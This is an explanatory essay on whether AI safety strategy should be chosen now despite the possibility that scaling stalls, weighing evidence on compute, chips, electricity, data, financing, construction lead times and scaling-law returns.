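# Should AI safety strategy be chosen now if scaling may stall before transformative AI?

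## The argument for postponing the choice

AI safety is the work of preventing large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through misuse or through systems acting in ways nobody intended. University researchers, teams inside AI companies, charitable funders and government institutes all take part. None of them can do everything at once, so each has to choose a strategy, which means committing people, money or political effort to one way of reducing the risk over others. One funder might pay for better tests of models that companies are about to release, while another might spend the same money on scholarships for researchers who will finish their training in the 2030s.

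Which of these is wiser depends in part on how soon we get transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord plans around this threshold in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He explains that most plans need to produce results before transformative AI arrives, and that the upheaval would probably disrupt any that would produce results later. Nobody knows the date, so planners work with timelines, which are probability distributions over when transformative AI arrives. Ord gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2038, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

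The date of transformative AI depends heavily on scaling, which means improving AI with more computing power ("compute"), data and money while the methods stay broadly the same. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for outcomes, such as solving a problem whose answer a computer can check. Developers can also use inference scaling, which gives the finished model more compute so that it works longer on each answer. If all of these stopped producing improvements, AI would stall, meaning that the rate at which its capability improves would undergo a large and lasting fall. Slower growth in a single input does not count as a stall.

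Some people argue that because a stall may come before transformative AI does, it is too early to choose a safety strategy.

### From "too far off" to "too uncertain"

People have long called AI safety work premature, but they used to give a different reason. Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recalled in her newsletter *Rising Tide* that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "short timelines" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. Even that claim needed defending, and one 2016 post devoted 8,500 words to the case for a more than 10% chance by 2036. Those who accepted it wanted to start work at once because safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies could take years or decades. Their opponents saw no sign of very advanced AI within the next 30 years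 and preferred to leave the matter alone and deal with bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner thinks both positions made sense given those timelines.

Forecasts then became shorter. By April 2025, when Toner wrote, people with short timelines were talking about a few years, and many with long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is about what a short timeline used to be. This weakens the older argument, because if preparation takes a decade or two, even the sceptics' own figures are a reason to begin. Some people still make that argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who play down the risk because it is distant, on the grounds that future people will be better placed to act.

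People who argue for waiting today don't have to show that transformative AI is far off. Their argument requires only that its arrival date be uncertain, and the possibility that scaling will stall makes it uncertain.

### The six premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Present progress in AI rests on scaling.
2. Scaling may stall before transformative AI arrives.
3. The date of transformative AI is therefore too uncertain to plan around.
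4. The best strategy depends on that date.
5. Waiting will make the forecast firmer.
6. Waiting costs less than choosing wrongly.

So it is too early to choose.

The conclusion follows only if all six premises hold. If progress came mainly from new ideas, trouble with scaling would matter little. If the best strategy were the same whether transformative AI arrived in 2029 or 2049, it could be chosen without knowing the date. If the forecast will be no firmer in 2030 than it is now, waiting until then won't help, and if delay does more harm than a mistaken choice, even a much better forecast may not justify the wait. Someone could doubt the date for reasons unrelated to scaling, but that would be a different argument, and it would still depend on premises 4 to 6.

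There is good evidence that progress rests on scaling, at least up to early 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how strongly the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark exam, were associated with training compute, release date and developer. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the field were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

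Much of the value of better algorithms may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale, and partly by extrapolation) to two changes. Developers moved from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and they rebalanced model size against the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale, so a developer limited to small models would have gained much less from them. If that is right, better algorithms would do less to offset a compute shortage than they appear to.

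This evidence leaves out inference scaling, however, because Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it learned from. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, including inference scaling. Those techniques also use a lot of compute, so premise 1 probably still holds, but it now covers several kinds of scaling.

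Premise 2 requires only that a stall be possible. Bengio and colleagues think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute cannot keep growing at its past rate. Few people would deny a claim this weak. But the evidence people offer that a stall is likely, or has already begun, often concerns something else.

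### Four meanings of "wall"

People who report that AI has "hit a wall" may mean any of four things:

- The inputs stop growing. Developers cannot get more chips, power, data or money.
- Each extra unit of input buys less improvement than the one before.
- Measured capability stops rising.
- The effects on the world stay small, whatever the systems can do.

Any of these can happen without the others. Imagine a company that sells a coding model and trains a new version every year. In one version of its future, a chip shortage freezes its compute. Its engineers can still write better training problems and find better data, and for some time the model keeps improving. Something partly like this happened in 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how leading scores rose that year from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very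 hard questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days. The gains came largely without larger training runs. (The likeness is only partial, since developers were spending more compute on each answer.)

Even a company that can get all the chips it can pay for gets less improvement from each additional chip. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from a standard scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Cutting errors from 10% to 5% therefore takes about 90 times the compute, and cutting them to 2.5% takes about 8,100 times the original amount. But if the company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, its error rate falls by the same proportion every year, and customers see steady improvement. These diminishing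 returns are part of the scaling law and were present throughout the years of fast progress, so they are not evidence that anything has changed.

The company's test results could also level off while the model keeps getting more useful. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work at fixed intervals and wants it to be right more often. Her measure cannot exceed 100%, so she notices less difference between versions as the agent nears that limit. The other wants the agent to handle the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. (A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time.) Using the same sequence of models, the first engineer could report a plateau and the second steady progress.

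Finally, suppose the model improves on every measure, but the company's clients hardly change how they work. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, points out that inertia, regulation and entrenched interests can slow adoption across the economy without slowing AI development itself. But he adds that if inertia is a major obstacle, that may be a sign that the systems are still too inflexible to fit in where people need them.

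A stall means that capability has stopped rising on a measure that can still go higher. A shortage of inputs or falling returns might cause a stall, but neither is a stall in itself. AI could have little effect on the world even if capability has not stalled.

Much of the recent talk about walls should be read with this in mind. In November 2026, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes an expert panel every five years, published its third report. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered it under a headline about scaling "running out of road". The panel found that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the largest models costs too much. It also found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way." These findings concern inputs and effects.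 On capability, however, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expected the next five to be just as surprising if that pace holds. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), based on a separate annual survey, also describes capabilities as advancing quickly, and faster than people's ability to measure and manage them.

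The panel also used "scaling" more narrowly than many people do, to mean building systems with ever more compute and data. The move to reasoning and inference-time compute departs from scaling in that sense, but under the broader definition it is still scaling, with the money spent at a different stage. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether scaling has run into trouble.

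*The great Generative AI unraveling*, written the same week by the long-standing AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), is mostly about money: expensive training, price wars and elusive profits. Marcus grants that one can argue the technology is improving, but doubts it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in. Investors who came to agree with him might cut funding, which could cause a stall later, though a forecast of that stall would be mainly about money and only secondarily about capability.

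### Two strategies that pull apart

Even if scaling may stall, premise 3 requires that the date of transformative AI be too uncertain to plan around, which is a much stronger claim than that the date is uncertain. Newman comes close to making the stronger claim. He thinks radical uncertainty about when AI will be able to cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity makes it extremely difficult to know what to do about almost any important question in AI policy. Ord starts from much the same uncertainty but concludes that people should plan for the whole range of dates. He compares a government that picks the date it likes best to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor knows enough to plan for an eruption, even without a date.

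The arrival date of transformative AI matters to the choice of strategy because some strategies clearly do better at some dates than at others. A team might spend the next two years improving safety practice inside today's leading AI companies by testing models before release, monitoring models in use, and writing detailed plans based on existing techniques. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, it will probably come from one of those companies, and the team's work will be in place. If it arrives in the 2040s, other companies may be in the lead, perhaps in another country, with a different technology. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

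A second team sets out to found a research field and train students to work in it. Ord recalls that Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance about ten years ago, and that he himself did not understand what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. A team that begins something similar today can hope for the same result in the mid-2030s. If transformative AI arrived in 2029, the team would have only a few doctoral students still in training.

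Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives more examples of the same split. Outreach to high-school and college students looks much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same goes for backing candidates for junior political office, who need time to rise, and for building up a safety community in China. Plans that rely on techniques ready for use today look best if time is short. Premise 4 is therefore true of some choices, though the paper also describes many strategies as useful across a range of timelines.

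Waiting improves the forecast but lowers each team's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If both start at the end of 2026, one finishes in 2028 and the other in 2036. A two-year wait moves those dates to 2030 and 2038, so the first team's work would come too late if transformative AI arrives between 2028 and 2030, as would the second team's if it arrives between 2036 and 2038.

Given its drawbacks, waiting makes sense only if it leads to a firmer forecast. Newman gives some reason to hope that it will. In early 2025 he listed signs that would distinguish a fast path from a slow one, including reasoning models that do well outside mathematics and code, agents that keep to a plan for hours, and spending on data centres that keeps growing exponentially. On a fast path, he expected more or less all of them to appear by 2026. But he doubted that outsiders could see the most important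 sign, how far AI is speeding up AI research. Ord is more pessimistic and thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to lift until the events are already happening.

Whether postponing a choice does more harm than choosing wrongly depends on what someone would otherwise choose. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers a case in which governments prepare in the 2020s and transformative AI does not come until 2050. The main apparent loss is some early spending on testing facilities, trained staff and monitoring, all of which stay useful. Premature regulation is riskier because it can favour rich incumbents over start-ups, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage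 an unknowable amount of research. A funder deciding whether to train more evaluators therefore has much less reason to wait than a legislature deciding whether to license AI models.

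## Whether compute, data, power and money can keep growing

Scaling might stall because developers run out of something they need, but by late 2026 they had not. *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown about 5× a year since 2020. By its figures, this growth comes roughly from a 1.5× yearly increase in chip performance per dollar and a 3.5× yearly increase in the cost of a leading training run, which multiply to about 5×.

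In 2024, the same group's study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing at 4× a year, the rate at the time, given limits on electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the minimum time each training step takes, which extra chips cannot shorten). It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known. Growing that much would take about four years at 4.5× a year.

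Bengio and colleagues still largely agree, and think neither chips nor energy will prevent growth at current rates before 2030, provided that investment holds up. Their chapter gives two figures for how much compute could grow by then, 125-fold in the opening summary and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. At 5× a year, compute would take three years to reach the first figure and about five to reach the second.

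The 2024 study was about technical feasibility. Money, construction time and the leading companies' share of the world's chips now look like tighter limits than power or data.

### Chips

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for hardware. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

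Training runs have therefore been growing much faster than the supply of chips, which is possible only while each run uses a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, and that this capacity grows 2.3× a year. If that continued and runs kept growing 4–5× a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five to seven years. Growth in training runs has to slow before then, and how soon depends on how large a share of the world's chips the leading companies can get.

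Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still under half. The rest runs recommendation feeds, smaller companies' models and much else. OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4× a year and the world's about 3×. If the two leading companies held 20% at the end of 2025 and grew at OpenAI's pace, they would hold 40% by mid-2028 and about 80% by the end of 2030. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

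They will also have to outbid other users for AI chips, whose rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May. A company short of chips has to choose between serving paying users and training its next model, and demand from users seems to be growing faster than supply. The June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, reported that the world's capacity to produce tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) was growing 3–4× a year, while demand seemed to be growing about 10×. All this suggests that the chip limit will start to slow the leaders' growth between about 2028 and 2030, bringing it down from 4–5× a year to something like 2.5–3×.

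### Electricity

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year as of 2025, and that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now draw around a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes.

Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts, and they think the power infrastructure being built in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. If the record for power at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 10 gigawatts in 2029. Developers can go somewhat further by spreading a run over several sites, so that no single local grid has to supply all the power.

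Power used to look like the first limit developers would reach. Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought companies could probably find the chips and the capital but might struggle to find the electricity. The estimates for electricity have not changed much since, but capital now looks less certain.

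### Data

Developers have been enlarging their training datasets about 2.5× a year, and estimates of how much good text is available vary widely. Bengio and colleagues put the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens, and say that developers already train on datasets approaching that size. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. The estimates probably differ because they define high quality differently. If datasets keep growing 2.5× a year, the thirtyfold difference amounts to less than four years of growth.

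Training would continue even after the text ran out. Video could supply 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> tokens, at least a hundred times the lower estimate for text, though a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Developers can also have models write their own training data. In mathematics and programming, a model proposes solutions, a computer checks them, and the correct ones are used in the next round of training. Developers can therefore make up for a shortage of data by using more compute, and this is the main reason *AI in 2030* predicts that data will last until 2030 even if human-written text does not.

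The method works much less well where answers are hard to check, as in strategic planning, creative writing or proposing scientific hypotheses. Training on unchecked output risks "model collapse", in which errors build up from one generation of models to the next. If data runs short, I therefore expect mathematics and code to improve faster than other skills.

### Money

Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026 and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If costs kept rising 3.5× a year, a frontier run would cost about $75 billion by early 2030.

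The data centres cost far more than any one training run. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle provide most of the money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that the five companies' capital spending is growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that this had already happened in the second quarter. According to The Next Web (2026), Amazon's cash left over after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%.

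These companies are still very profitable, and they can raise money in other ways. Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares, and Amazon issued bonds. But a build-out that depends on outside money can continue only while investors and lenders will provide it. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it more likely that stress in one area will spread to others. It also thought share prices looked high on some measures and depended on AI producing the profits investors expect.

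Bengio and colleagues describe how this could slow AI progress. Companies are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on AI while consumer trust in it is still low and many businesses struggle to use it well. If the revenue doesn't come, companies may cut investment sharply. Training compute would then grow much more slowly than 5× a year, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. This could happen even if models keep improving as expected. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

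So far the revenue has come. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter, and by May it was reportedly approaching $45 billion. This is strong evidence against the simplest story of a bust, in which nobody wants the product. It doesn't settle the matter, because the two companies were together earning at a rate of roughly $85 billion a year by mid-2026, while Wall Street expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending for the year. (The comparison is rough. Other companies earn money from AI too, and chips last for several years.)

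AI spending will reach a limit even if investors remain satisfied. Annual AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer take more chips from others, growing their compute 4× a year would require the world to more than double this spending annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Money will therefore probably limit the growth of compute before 2030, and it could do so at any time if investors lose confidence.

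### Construction time

Larger projects also take longer to finish. Edelman and Ho built a forecast on this for Epoch AI in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). They argue that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors are more likely to fund something like a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting products are on sale, see what they earn, and then decide about the next step. The wait, or lead time, depends on what the developer has to build:

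| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory substantially | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

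Across the whole range, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was expanding it about 2.2× a year. If that growth rate held, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would push this to around 2035. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time itself grows by only about two years. The total delay is about five years because the extra waiting at each step adds up.

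Edelman and Ho say the true effect could be half their estimate, which they give in that passage as eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year. They also list ways around the problem. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before it goes on sale.

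The slowdown seems to be arriving later than Edelman and Ho expected. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, whereas their forecast assumed growth of 2.2×. They also gave Meta's Hyperion data centre as an example of a slow project, due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) by January 2028, about two and a half times as much as the largest site today. Gigawatt sites generally take about 2.1 years to build by Epoch AI's count, which starts when land clearing or construction begins and so excludes planning.

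The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than the current leader, xAI's Colossus 2, until Hyperion opens in the second half of 2027. Several very large sites should then bring the record back to its trend, so a pause in the first half of 2027 would not by itself show that scaling has ended.

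### What slower compute would do to capability

Slower growth in compute would cause a stall only if capability depends on compute closely enough. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would follow if it did. Their model has two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon $Y$ depends on its training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms $A$:

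$$Y = F(AC)$$

The second describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is the compute that developers spend on experiments, $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms is limited by the compute available for testing ideas, not by the supply of people or AI systems to think of them.

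When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the second equation implies that algorithms soon improve at a rate proportional to that growth rate. Growth in compute then both makes training runs bigger and makes algorithms better. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew exponentially at steady rates. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive their main result, that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and time horizons that used to double every 7 months will double every 14 months.

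Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay nearly the same while compute varies. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and ten times the compute gave a time horizon nearly three times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the top. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

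The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. The delays also grow if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. In that case, a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

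The assumption about researchers makes little difference if the researchers are human. When Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to the second equation, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption matters much more if AI systems can do the research, because their numbers could grow very quickly. The model is built in a way that excludes a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more compute.

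The trend that the 2033 forecast starts from is already out of date. METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks ("AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..."). From 27 hours, time horizons would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027 at the new rate, or by mid-2028 at the old rate of doubling every seven months. Either way, models would be able to do month-long tasks at about the time the compute slowdown was due to begin, so the 2033 forecast is probably several years too late.

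The model also can't fully explain the faster trend. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3× a year, which is close to the growth of OpenAI's research compute in the original data. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about 10× a year. Under the model, compute would also have to grow about 10× a year, but OpenAI's total compute has been growing about 4×, so something else must be contributing. It may be inference scaling, which the model leaves out, or each unit of compute may now produce more capability than it did. In the second case, a compute slowdown would still slow progress by the proportion Whitfill and colleagues estimate. If the extra speed comes from a source that needs little compute, the slowdown would have less effect.

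### A sudden stop or a gradual slowing

Most of these limits would slow AI's inputs gradually. Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, their supply can still grow as fast as the chip industry does. Companies short of power at one site can move part of the work to another, and longer construction times delay new data centres but leave existing ones running. Epoch AI expects slower compute growth around the end of the decade but sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

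Financing could slow AI progress more abruptly, because investors can change their minds in a week. Suppose they froze spending on AI at its present level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.5× a year, spending on chips 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3×, which together increase "effective compute" about 11× a year. A freeze would remove the growth in spending and leave about 4.5× a year, reducing the growth rate by nearly 40% on a logarithmic scale. But if algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute as tightly as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would slow down too. The growth rate of time horizons would then fall by about 70%, lengthening a doubling time of 3.6 months to about a year.

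A 70% fall would be a stall if it lasted, even though AI would still be improving faster than most industries. A crash in which investors cut spending instead of freezing it would do more damage, though the chips already installed would keep working. I think compute growth will most likely slow gradually from around 2028, with a smaller chance that it slows earlier and more sharply if financing fails.

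## Whether more compute still buys more capability

AI progress could stall even if compute keeps growing, because the extra compute might stop making models better. Researchers study this with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it and are fitted to experimental results.

### What a scaling law predicts

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its error is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes the classic scaling results. A 2020 paper covered models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Performance improved predictably as either model size or data increased, as long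 as the other was not in short supply. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that for every fourfold increase in compute, a developer should double both the model's size and the amount of data.

The error falls as a power of compute:

$$L = kC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $C$ is the compute, $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by about 11%, leaving 79% of the original. Halving the error takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute.

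That looks much worse than the ninetyfold increase that Fogelson and colleagues calculated for halving the error. Their figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. The difference depends largely on which error researchers count. Most sentences can continue in several sensible ways, so even a perfect model would often guess wrong. The exponent is typically near 0.05 when researchers include this unavoidable error and near 0.15 when they leave it out.

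With either exponent, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the compute, so steady gains have always needed exponential spending. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion cuts the error by the same proportion as going from $1 million to $10 million did. With an exponent of 0.05, growing compute 5× a year cuts the error by about 8% a year, and growing it 2.5× a year cuts the error by about 4.5%. A company that added the same amount of compute every year would cut the error by 3.4% in the second year and 0.5% in the eleventh.

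An 11% cut in error can make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a model learns from worked arithmetic problems, and 11% of its error comes from the digits of the answers. The rest comes from the wording, such as whether an author writes "so" or "therefore". If the model learns to calculate, its error falls by 11% and it goes from getting nearly every answer wrong to getting nearly every answer right. Whitfill and colleagues found a less extreme effect in real models, where ten times the compute gave a time horizon nearly three times as long. *Scaling AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that shrinking gains can still justify rising costs because small jumps in performance may unlock valuable or risky capabilities.

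The scaling law could hold exactly while the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute fell, if models lowered their error by learning obscure facts and turns of phrase that few customers need.

### Pretraining

Ord estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. In the worked example, a 100-fold increase cuts the error by 21%. OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, or half a step on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

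One explanation is that scaling up pretraining was no longer worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from autumn 2025, gives another explanation, that OpenAI did not have enough chips. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000, probably more. The company would have had to commit about half its chips for three months while it also needed them to serve users and run experiments, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible."

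The old pace was also too fast to sustain. Building a model 100 times larger every two years requires compute to grow tenfold a year. Compute actually grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate the same increase takes nearly three years.

Companies also had a better use for their chips in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer and offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". On this view, companies would return to larger pretraining runs once the cheap gains from reasoning ran out and the new data centres opened. You's forecast was that there would be no new run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations until 2027.

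This reply explains why pretraining compute stopped growing, but it doesn't show that a model pretrained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been worth building. The nearest thing to a test is xAI's Grok 4. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result with money, while other companies had better algorithms. If so, Grok 4 is weak evidence of what a company with both money and better algorithms would achieve.

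Large models also cost more to run. CSET noted that users and developers prefer to download mid-sized models even when the same providers offer larger, more powerful ones for free. A bigger pretraining run might therefore improve a model as much as the scaling law predicts and still lose money.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the progress since late 2024 has come from reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) concludes that most of the improvement came from letting the models think for longer, rather than from the training itself. Reinforcement learning enables a model to get better answers by using ten or a hundred times as many tokens. It also improves answers of a fixed length, but he estimates that this gain is too small to drive AI progress.

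He reached this by comparing how fast benchmark scores rose with each kind of compute, using data from OpenAI's reasoning models. In the preprint version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he calculates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, or twice as many tenfold increases.

Ord then compares both with pretraining. Earlier estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Ord doubles this to six tenfold increases for reinforcement learning, and so estimates that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

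Ord argues that reinforcement learning helped so much in 2025, despite its poor returns, because companies had been spending very little on it. A company that spends $500 million on pretraining a model and $500,000 on reinforcement learning can multiply the second sum by a thousand and only double its total bill. The next thousandfold increase would cost $500 billion. In autumn 2025, researchers at Epoch AI similarly thought that training after pretraining probably couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year.

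Ord calls the millionfold figure an educated guess, and it depends on several rough steps. The data come from one company's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, and later training methods may be more efficient. His split between training and thinking time is also partly an accounting choice, because an untrained model given 100 times more tokens would waste most of them. Some of the gain from the extra tokens is therefore due to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may also matter without raising general ability by a whole GPT generation. If it made models good enough at a few skills, such as writing software and running experiments, companies could use those skills to improve everything else.

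### Inference

On Ord's figures, scaling inference has better returns than scaling reinforcement learning, but a company pays for the extra inference again with every answer. How far companies can scale it therefore depends on what the work is worth. If the reasoning tokens for an answer cost one cent, using 100 times as many would cost $1, and using 10,000 times as many would cost $100. That is too much to pay for tidying up an email, but it is cheap for engineering work that would take a skilled person a week.

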